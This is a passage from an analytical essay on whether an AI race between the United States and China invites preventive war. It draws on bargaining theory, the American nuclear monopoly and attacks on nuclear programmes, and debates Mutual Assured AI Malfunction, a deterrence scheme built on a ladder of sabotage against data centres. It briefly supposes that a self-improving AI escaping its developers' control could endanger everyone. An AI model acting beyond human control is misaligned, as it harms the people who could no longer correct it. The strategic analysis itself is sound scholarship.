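The bargaining model explains why sudden changes in power are dangerous, but not whether two rivals are safer when they are equal or when one is far ahead. Political scientists have argued about that for decades. If a large American lead in AI keeps the peace, Washington has a reason beyond self-interest to preserve that lead, but if parity is safer, a Chinese catch-up might be good for both countries.

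### The rival theories

Balance-of-power theory holds that peace is safer when states are about equally strong. No world government protects states, so each has to rely on its own strength, and a state that faces an equal can't expect to win easily. If one state grows much stronger than the rest, nobody can stop it from imposing its will. On this view, the main danger from AI is a monopoly on it, whoever holds it.

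Power transition theory predicts, by contrast, that peace is safer under one dominant state. A weak state won't attack a far stronger one because it would lose, and the strong state has little need to attack because it already gets most of what it wants. War becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up in power. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980) on 20 cases of rivalry between leading powers. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one rival was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten. The pattern is striking, but 20 cases are very few.

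According to the publisher's summary of *Parity and War*, a later collection that tests and extends Organski and Kugler's work, one nation's dominance preserves peace when that nation supports the status quo. A country that used a lead in AI to demand new borders or trade rules would not meet that condition.

In Powell's (1996) formal model of bargaining, neither a balance of power nor the dominance of one state is safer in itself. The risk of war depends on the mismatch between how much power each state has and how much it currently gets. Suppose one state holds 90% of a disputed territory. If it would also win a war nine times out of ten, its rival has nothing to gain by fighting. If the two are equally strong, the rival could expect about half the territory from a war, minus the costs, and may well fight for it. Parity is therefore dangerous only when the existing division is unequal.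 A big shift in AI capability would create such a mismatch unless influence and territory shifted with it.

#### One superpower

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal, and scholars debated whether that was good for peace. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that it was. In his view, America's lead in wealth, military strength and technology was so large that no other state could hope to compete for first place, which removed the kind of rivalry behind the biggest wars. The other major powers also had less reason to fear one another, since none could start a serious war without considering what the United States would do. He expected this arrangement to last for decades.

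Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that Wohlforth had looked only at great powers. A dominant state has no equal to restrain it, and a weak state that defies it has no great-power sponsor. The weak state may arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack to stop it. The United States fought Iraq in 1991 and 2003, Serbia in 1999 and the Taliban government of Afghanistan from 2001. By Monteiro's count, the first two decades of American dominance made up less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war.

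Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because they are counting different wars. Levy (2017) notes in *War and Peace* that the great powers have not fought each other since the Second World War, the longest such peace in 500 years. This leaves out the Korean War, where American and Chinese troops fought from 1950, because China is not counted as a great power at that time. But the long peace covers more than 40 years of rivalry between two superpowers as well as the years of American dominance, and nuclear weapons existed throughout, so we can't tell from it which distribution of power kept the peace.

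### What the statistics show

Because there have been so few great powers, most researchers study pairs of states of every size. For each pair in each year, they record how unequal the two were and whether a war or a lesser dispute began. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) did this for all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely if one side was overwhelmingly stronger, which favours power transition theory. But the power gap was only the fifth most important of six conditions. Sharing a border mattered most, followed by the lack of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy.

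Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, shows how unstable such rankings are. When Bremer revised his model a year later to include one more factor, the presence of a world leader, democracy rose from fourth place to first and alliances stopped mattering. Ray also tabulates later studies by other researchers, 11 of which included the ratio between the two states' capabilities. Eight of those found less conflict between unequal states, one found more, and two found no clear relationship. Ray chose the studies partly by personal preference, and most of them looked at militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to actual fighting and often have different causes from wars.

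Geography might also explain the link between parity and disputes. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, points out that new states appear in regional clusters, as when an empire breaks up, and that their relative strength then changes little. Neighbours are therefore often about equally strong, and they also have borders to fight over. Once Gibler accounted for the conditions in which states formed, the link disappeared.

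#### Unequal pairs and powerful states

Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, found a different complication. Unequal pairs do seem to fight less, but powerful countries fight more, because they have more means and more reasons to. A simplified version of his model shows how the two effects combine. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the logarithms of the stronger and the weaker country's power:

**log of conflict risk = a + b(s₁ + s₂) − c(s₁ − s₂)**

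Here *b* measures how much power itself raises the risk and *c* how much inequality lowers it. A one-unit gain in power changes the log of the risk by *b* − *c* if the stronger country makes it and by *b* + *c* if the weaker one does. Hegre concludes that a gain in power by one country alone raises the risk of conflict, so *b* must be larger than *c*. Conflict then becomes somewhat more likely when the stronger country pulls further ahead, and more likely still when the weaker one catches up. This result therefore doesn't support a policy of widening the American lead in AI, even though unequal pairs of countries look more peaceful.

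A more recent analysis, Williams's online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, finds the same tension in data from 1816 to 2014. The stronger country in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation, as balance-of-power theory predicts, but unequal pairs have fewer confrontations overall, as power transition theory predicts. Williams says he doesn't know why the results conflict. Both can be true if a growing gap in power makes both countries less likely to start a confrontation but deters the weaker one more.

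Either way, the effect is very small. In his first analysis, doubling one country's strength relative to another's raises the odds that it will start a confrontation by about 6%, while being neighbours multiplies those odds by about 23.

Beck, King and Zeng, in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, suggest that the causes of war barely matter for most pairs of states, which have almost no chance of fighting anyway, but matter a lot for the few pairs already close to conflict. Bolivia and Burma, for example, will stay at peace whatever their relative strength. The United States and China are the pair that matters most for AI, and relative strength could matter a lot for them even if its average effect, over thousands of pairs like Bolivia and Burma, is small.

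#### Measuring power

All these studies need a measure of power, and the usual one is poor. The standard index averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and city dwellers. China has scored higher than the United States on this index for many years. Researchers use the index to calculate a capability ratio for each pair of states. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that this ratio predicts the winners of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing.

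Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to combine the same data more flexibly. The resulting score, an estimate of each side's chance of winning, predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did. When they used it to repeat an earlier study of power and conflict, they reached a different conclusion. Williams thinks the choice of measure seldom matters much, since the available measures all rise and fall together, but it did matter in this replication.

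Distance is another problem, because armies lose strength far from home. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers have generally overlooked this, and finds no consensus among them on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to start disputes. AI would make it harder to adjust for distance, because a cyberattack doesn't weaken with distance the way an army does.

#### Expected shifts in power

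The evidence on expected changes in power is more useful for AI than the evidence on parity. Leaders react to the shifts they foresee, so a study that records only the shifts that happened misses what drove their decisions. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. The better a state's forecast chance of winning a future war, the more likely the other state was to start a war against it, as the commitment problem predicts. This evidence is limited because nobody knows whether the leaders' own forecasts resembled the model's.

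*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a model in which unlikely but extreme shifts in power are more dangerous than probable but moderate ones. A breakthrough to superintelligence would be an unlikely but extreme shift. The claim about extreme shifts remains theoretical, because the paper's data, on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992, support a different prediction of the model, that high interest rates on government debt make war more likely.

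### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest precedent for a technological monopoly is the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. American leaders knew that they would eventually lose this advantage.

Some people wanted to act before then. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any unallied country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, after the American monopoly had ended, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech, and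 President Truman said a week later that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

Preventive war looked much less attractive to the people who would have had to plan it. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. It had also sent most of its army home. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun much of western Europe even while Soviet cities were being bombed. The matter didn't seem urgent either, since the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely get the bomb in 1953. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected a surprise attack because it probably wouldn't force a Soviet surrender and because many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

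The moral objection was probably sincere, but the military case was so weak that it is hard to know how much the objection mattered. In the bargaining model's terms, the monopoly did not give the United States a way to win quickly or without heavy losses. A monopoly with hundreds of bombs and long-range missiles would have been a harder test of American restraint.

#### What the monopoly obtained

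The atomic bomb helped bring about Japan's surrender, though historians dispute how much it contributed compared with the Soviet Union's entry into the war. The American monopoly on the bomb won no obvious concessions from the Soviet Union afterwards. The American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating at a conference in London in September 1945, but they conceded almost nothing. Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, blockaded West Berlin for almost a year and rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. During the blockade the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these planes couldn't carry atomic bombs, and the city survived because of an airlift of food and coal.

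The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, but no one can confirm this without knowing whether Stalin ever meant to attack. The monopoly did not slow the Soviet bomb project, which Stalin sped up after Hiroshima with the help of spies in the American project.

Later confrontations between nuclear and non-nuclear states also suggest that a nuclear monopoly does little to help a state get its way. China fought the United States in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In each case the weaker side correctly judged that its opponent wouldn't use nuclear weapons over what was at stake.

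That judgement might not hold for AI. A nuclear threat is hard to believe in a small dispute because carrying it out would be so extreme. A state with far better AI could use it in limited ways, such as reading a rival's messages, disabling a port or outmanoeuvring its diplomats, without risking a catastrophe each time. AI dominance could therefore be more useful for coercion than the atomic monopoly was, and more alarming to other states.

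### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The United States never bombed the Soviet nuclear project, but states have attacked other nuclear projects. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. The table groups the attacks he describes.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Setting and result |
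|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | World war; one failed raid, then bombing and sabotage |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran–Iraq War; minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Surprise raid; reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iran–Iraq War; several raids, varying damage |
| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi sites | Gulf War; some sites escaped because nobody knew of them |
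| 1993 | United States | Uranium enrichment plant, Iraq | Punishment for obstructing inspectors; programme set back |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi plant with machine tools for centrifuges | Part of a wider bombing campaign |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al Kibar, Syria | Surprise raid; heavy damage |

Only four of these attacks took place outside a full-scale war, and none of them led to one. The Osirak raid of 1981 killed 11 people. Some attacks that never happened might have been worse. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the strike could well have led to war. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending Taiwanese saboteurs, and the Clinton administration came close to attacking North Korea in 1994.

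#### When attacks were likelier

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear programme. This was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.9 to 4.8.

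The finding on regime type is less secure than it looks. Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear country attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built the bomb. But Australia, Britain and France were American allies. Other states did consider attacking democracies without that protection. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor in 1967, and Pakistan considered striking India's facilities in 1984.

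More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers in general, though it seems to have done so in some of Fuhrmann's own cases. Fear of the consequences was one reason the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean sites, and Indian officials worried about international criticism. With so few attacks to study, a statistical test could easily miss a deterrent that works only some of the time.

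In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. All three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions applied. They attacked even though Iran had several important facilities instead of one, which Fuhrmann had thought years earlier made an attack less likely to succeed than the raids on Iraq and Syria.

#### Hidden programmes

A government usually chooses to build the weapons that shift power, but the bargaining model treats the shift as something that happens to both states. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a theory he published with Alexandre Debs in 2014 about what follows from that choice. If the rival can see the investment, it would attack before the weapons were ready, so the state doesn't invest and peace holds. If the investment might stay hidden, the state is tempted to finish the weapons in secret and present its rival with the result.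 Knowing this, the rival may attack on suspicion alone.

The theory implies that the better preventive attacks work, the more often they hit countries that had no weapons programme. Suppose an attack does the attacker 10 units of harm and a newly armed rival would do it 50. An attack that is certain to succeed then makes sense once the chance that a secret programme exists passes 20%, while one that succeeds only half the time requires a chance above 40%. An effective attacker therefore needs less evidence to attack. It also deters most states from starting a programme, so more of the states it suspects are innocent. Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the invaders found no nuclear weapons programme.

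### How far AI resembles these cases

#### Counting capability

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure AI capability. The United States and China look close to parity if one compares their models, but the United States looks dominant if one compares computing power. Balance-of-power theory implies that the present situation is safe if models are the right measure and dangerous if computing power is. Power transition theory implies the opposite. The statistical findings on parity and war are weak, and they can't guide AI policy until researchers know which measure predicts who would win a war.

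The findings on expectations don't depend on such a measure, since a mistaken belief can also prompt an attack. Debs and Monteiro's theory becomes more worrying if capability is hard to measure. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are running a shopping service or training a model that could design weapons. They also can't detect a better algorithm, which might matter as much as another thousand chips.

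#### Spread through commerce

The American government tried to keep its atomic knowledge secret and still lost its nuclear monopoly in four years. Open-weight models and distillation spread AI capability, so a monopoly on frontier models would probably be even shorter, unless AI began to improve itself too quickly for others to catch up. A monopoly on the most advanced chips could last much longer, because chip factories take years to build.

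Commerce also makes it harder to tell peaceful investment from threatening investment. Israel bombed Osirak even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection. Almost all AI infrastructure is also officially civilian, so a government that treated every big investment in AI as a military threat would see threats in any growing economy. Fuhrmann and Kreps's results suggest that it would worry mainly about its enemies. That finding seems likely to apply to AI, since it concerns how governments judge one another more than what they are building. India has had little reason to fear American data centres, but China has more, because it has fought the United States before and the two have opposed interests in Taiwan.

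#### Private ownership

The theories of parity and preponderance assume that a state can use the power within its borders. This is roughly true of soldiers and steel in wartime but uncertain for AI. Truman commanded the whole American atomic arsenal, whereas private companies hold most of America's AI capability. A rival might therefore overestimate what the US government could do with American AI, or might fear the American lead less because companies control it.

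Monteiro's argument about weaker states is the part of the preponderance debate that changes least with these differences, because it requires only that one state be far ahead, that some weaker states resist it, and that no equal restrain it. If the United States or China gained a large and lasting lead in AI, his theory implies that the most likely wars would be against small and medium-sized countries that tried to build their own deterrent. Nuclear weapons complicate this too, because they seem to protect states that already have them. Leaders have seriously considered striking such states' nuclear sites, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but the only such attack in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's missile fire at Israel's reactor in 1991, which missed. If Fearon is right that even AGI couldn't disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, countries with well-prepared nuclear forces would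 probably keep much of this protection however far they fell behind in AI.

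## Would states attack to prevent or preserve an AI monopoly?

A country that was behind in AI might launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming the only one with AGI, and a country that already had such a monopoly might launch one to stop others from getting AGI too. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, and because both have nuclear weapons, much of it is about whether AI could make those weapons useless.

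### Which kind of attack is likelier?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that could tempt leaders into a preventive war over AGI and apply them to three scenarios. They find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a war to preserve an AGI monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one.

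Whether a state attacks depends most on what its leaders believe about AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, concludes in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. These beliefs correspond closely to the size, speed and durability of a power shift in the bargaining model. A leader who expects AGI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, has much less reason to attack.

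Uncertainty about AGI may make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary that an Argentine university reposted.

The bargaining model itself gives little support to the claim that states are more likely to attack to preserve an AI monopoly than to prevent one. In the model, a leader whose rival is catching up has only slightly more reason to fight than a state that is about to fall behind an equal rival.

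The better argument is that the two attackers would differ in what they know and what they can do. A country with AGI has seen what it can do, whereas a country without it has to guess. The country with AGI could also use it in the attack, perhaps to disable a rival's project without much fighting. The country that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent to prevent a monopoly that might never happen.

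Past attacks on nuclear programmes loosely fit this pattern. Most experts believe Israel was the only nuclear power in its region when it bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, so it was preserving a monopoly. The clearest attempt to prevent one, the Allied campaign in Norway, took place during a world war. But Israel's targets had no nuclear weapons, and the United States never attacked the Soviet bomb project to preserve its own monopoly. By analogy, a country with the only AGI might attack a middle power's project but not a nuclear-armed rival's.

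The ranking also depends on how likely a monopoly is. Suppose that some country is sure to look as if it is heading for a monopoly but has only a one-in-five chance of getting there. Attacks to preserve a monopoly would then be more likely overall than attacks to prevent one only if they were more than five times as likely given the opportunity. If AI capabilities keep spreading as quickly as they have so far, attacks to prevent a monopoly might be the bigger danger because there would be more opportunities for them.

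*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reduce the risk of preventive war, notes that authors differ dramatically about how likely such a war is. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as an attack. A government that would never start a war over AI might still sabotage a rival's project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage already makes it unsafe for any country to bid for AI dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being hit first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data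 company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts its argument with AI that does AI research by itself, which it calls an intelligence recursion. The paper imagines a system that works at 100 times the pace of a human researcher, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a small lead could become an enormous one. The country running the recursion could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the resulting AI, and the AI might endanger everyone if it did not. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project in either case.

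Hendrycks and colleagues also think that a rival could stop a country's bid for AI dominance. Frontier AI depends on large data centres that are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that a country bidding for dominance should expect others to disable its project, and that a country that understands this will not try.

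They describe the possible responses as a ladder, on which states would start low and climb only if necessary:

1. Espionage against AI developers
2. Covert sabotage that slows or degrades a project
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

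#### What it needs to be stable

MAIM requires each side to know that the other is ready to act, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It also requires data centres to remain vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying AI projects. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and using inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, to protect its secrets.

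The standoff is supposed to be temporary. Its purpose is to delay superintelligence until states can agree on how to verify each other's restraint.

One difficulty with MAIM is that it works best if rival governments can get into AI companies' systems, yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals. A company could perhaps keep out terrorists and criminals without keeping out rival governments, but that would be an odd policy for a government to adopt openly.

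### Objections to MAIM

#### Thresholds and visibility

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, since everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has gone off. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no trigger as clear. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, makes the same objection in more detail. David Abecassis, who wrote it, checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

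Hendrycks has suggested automated AI research as the threshold, but Abecassis thinks it comes too late, because recursive self-improvement might finish before anyone could respond. A country could also approach the threshold gradually, handing over a bit more of the research to AI each month without ever doing anything dramatic enough to justify an attack. An earlier threshold based on what models can do would be hard to apply. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers also often find ways to improve a model after training.

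Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. If a rival misjudged the limit, the deterring state could make it clear with a small act of sabotage.

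The power-grid example is less convincing than it looks, because vague thresholds can deter actions that everyone notices but are much less useful for changes that people recognise only afterwards. A country that blacks out another's cities knows what it has done, and so does the victim. But when AI gradually takes over research, even the company involved may not be able to say when it crossed a threshold.

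A government must also believe in the danger before acting on it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might react too late. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones, and that intelligence agencies would spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, because that is their job.

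#### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without ending them. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Computing hardware is spread over many sites, comes in different types and belongs to different organisations, so one attack would be unlikely to disable most of it. He compares this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he calls a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

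Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is vulnerable now. Its data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would slow them down.

Delay may also be more useful than Abecassis suggests. A country can prevent a monopoly without ending its rival's project, as long as it doesn't fall too far behind. If Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, disrupting American development for six months could remove the lead, unless the United States set China back by the same amount. In that case, the gap would be unchanged and the two countries would be more hostile to each other.

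#### Whether the threat would deter

Even effective sabotage might not deter countries from pursuing AI. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having rivals destroy the project, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

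A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Let *G* be what a country would gain by winning the race instead of stopping, *q* the chance that sabotage ends its project, and *L* how much worse off it would then be than if it had stopped voluntarily. Racing pays if:

**(1 − q)G > qL**

If sabotage succeeds and the country loses nothing except the project, *L* is zero, so racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If *G* is 100 and sabotage works nine times out of ten, the threat deters a country only if *L* is more than about 11. That loss could include money already spent, the cost of protecting the project, and harm from whatever else the rival does in response.

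Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on such costs. They argue that a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would give others reason to take stronger measures. Even if the country kept racing, the threat might steer it towards less dangerous methods. Abecassis adds that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that was good on average if they were very likely to lose their investment.

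But the more *L* has to come from attacks on other things, the more MAIM shifts from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, while punishment threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. If sabotage alone isn't enough, states would have to threaten punishment from the top of the ladder, which Abecassis considers much more likely to get out of hand.

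He would move the threshold to an earlier stage that is easier to observe, such as manufacturing advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. The disadvantage is that states would be preventing all advanced AI, useful systems as well as dangerous projects.

#### Escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman and colleagues also worry that governments might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence itself. They say countries would fear each other's projects with or without MAIM, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose outright war if it had lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. On this view, agreed steps and better information make an existing danger easier to manage.

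Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the motive for sabotage. But if governments follow their advice by preparing attacks on each other's data centres and leaving their own exposed, an attack becomes easier to order in a crisis. They also say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. If two rival governments adopted that view, each could describe an attack on the other as self-defence.

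Other RAND researchers prefer to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Making the industry harder to disrupt conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. A rival could see a reinforced data centre as a sensible precaution or as preparation for a bid for dominance.

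#### Putting numbers on it

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China does the sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
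| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its proponents describe. They also give about a 17% chance that China seriously damages the American project and the United States does not back down. Not all of those cases would become wars, but they include the most dangerous outcomes. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney notes that the claims affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard. Still, the exercise shows that MAIM can fail peacefully, because China never acts, or violently, because it acts and the United States fights on.

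### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The case for a preventive attack is strongest if superintelligence would leave other countries helpless. It is easy to imagine this happening to a country without nuclear weapons. A nuclear power is harder to overcome, because it can destroy its enemy's cities even if its own army has lost.

In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI could change this only by making possible a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped all of them. He thinks neither is likely against a country that takes precautions such as using decoys and isolating its command systems from outside networks.

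#### A disarming first strike

An attacker would have to destroy submarines at sea, missile launchers on the road, bombers in the air and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. The attack would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people working as planned, and no one could rehearse it at full scale.

Destroying almost all of a country's nuclear warheads isn't enough. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only about a 13% chance of destroying all of them. On average, two would survive, and they could kill millions of people.

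An attacker could instead launch cyberattacks on command systems, but Fearon expects the effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

#### A perfect defence

Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less achievable. Newer missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country can add missiles and decoys until the defence can no longer track them, or deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia's concerns about American missile defence seem to have encouraged it to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences can't stop.

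He uses North Korea to illustrate how nuclear weapons still protect a weak country. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion and have allowed it to ignore American demands. A country whose AI made its economy many times larger would still face this problem when dealing with a nuclear-armed state.

Fearon compares war between powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the dispute then matters at least as much as its strength. A country with superior AI could lose such a contest to a weaker one that cared more.

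#### The case on the other side

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome that deterrence too. They suggest that AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, make a missile shield work, or produce weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

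Fearon has answers to the weapons they name, but he can't rebut an argument about weapons that nobody has imagined. He objects that if we assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere at once. Racing to build it wouldn't make sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with such power. He admits he could suggest no defence if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but adds that we might then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

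Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that we can usefully set such limits. They suggest that our speculating on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

A lot depends on how much time a rival would have to respond. Fearon stresses that good ideas for weapons still have to go through manufacturing, testing and training before an army can use them. If that takes years, a rival can watch and adapt, and his argument seems strong even if the AI is very capable. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, expect a country with the only superintelligence to develop and field new weapons much faster than its rivals could respond. AI can speed up weapons design, but no one knows how much it could speed up production, and a state could be attacked if its deterrent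 failed even once.

Fearon's position still seems the better guide to the next few years, since it rests on difficulties that attackers are known to face. It also weakens the case for a preventive attack, because a nuclear-armed country would have less to fear from a rival's monopoly and more to fear from attacking a nuclear-armed rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes the related point that losing the race would be much less terrible if AI gave the winner no decisive strategic advantage.

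He allows for smaller dangers. AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed without making it reliable, and in a severe crisis each side might then worry that the other was about to strike. Better AI could also help a country win a conventional war over territory that its opponent wouldn't risk nuclear war to defend.

### Reasons for doubt, and Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over superintelligence. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

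The first reason may not last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he takes AI seriously, though he could have meant economic competition. They also think that AI coding tools may already be an early stage of AI improving itself. The other two reasons don't depend on what leaders think of superintelligence, so they should last longer.

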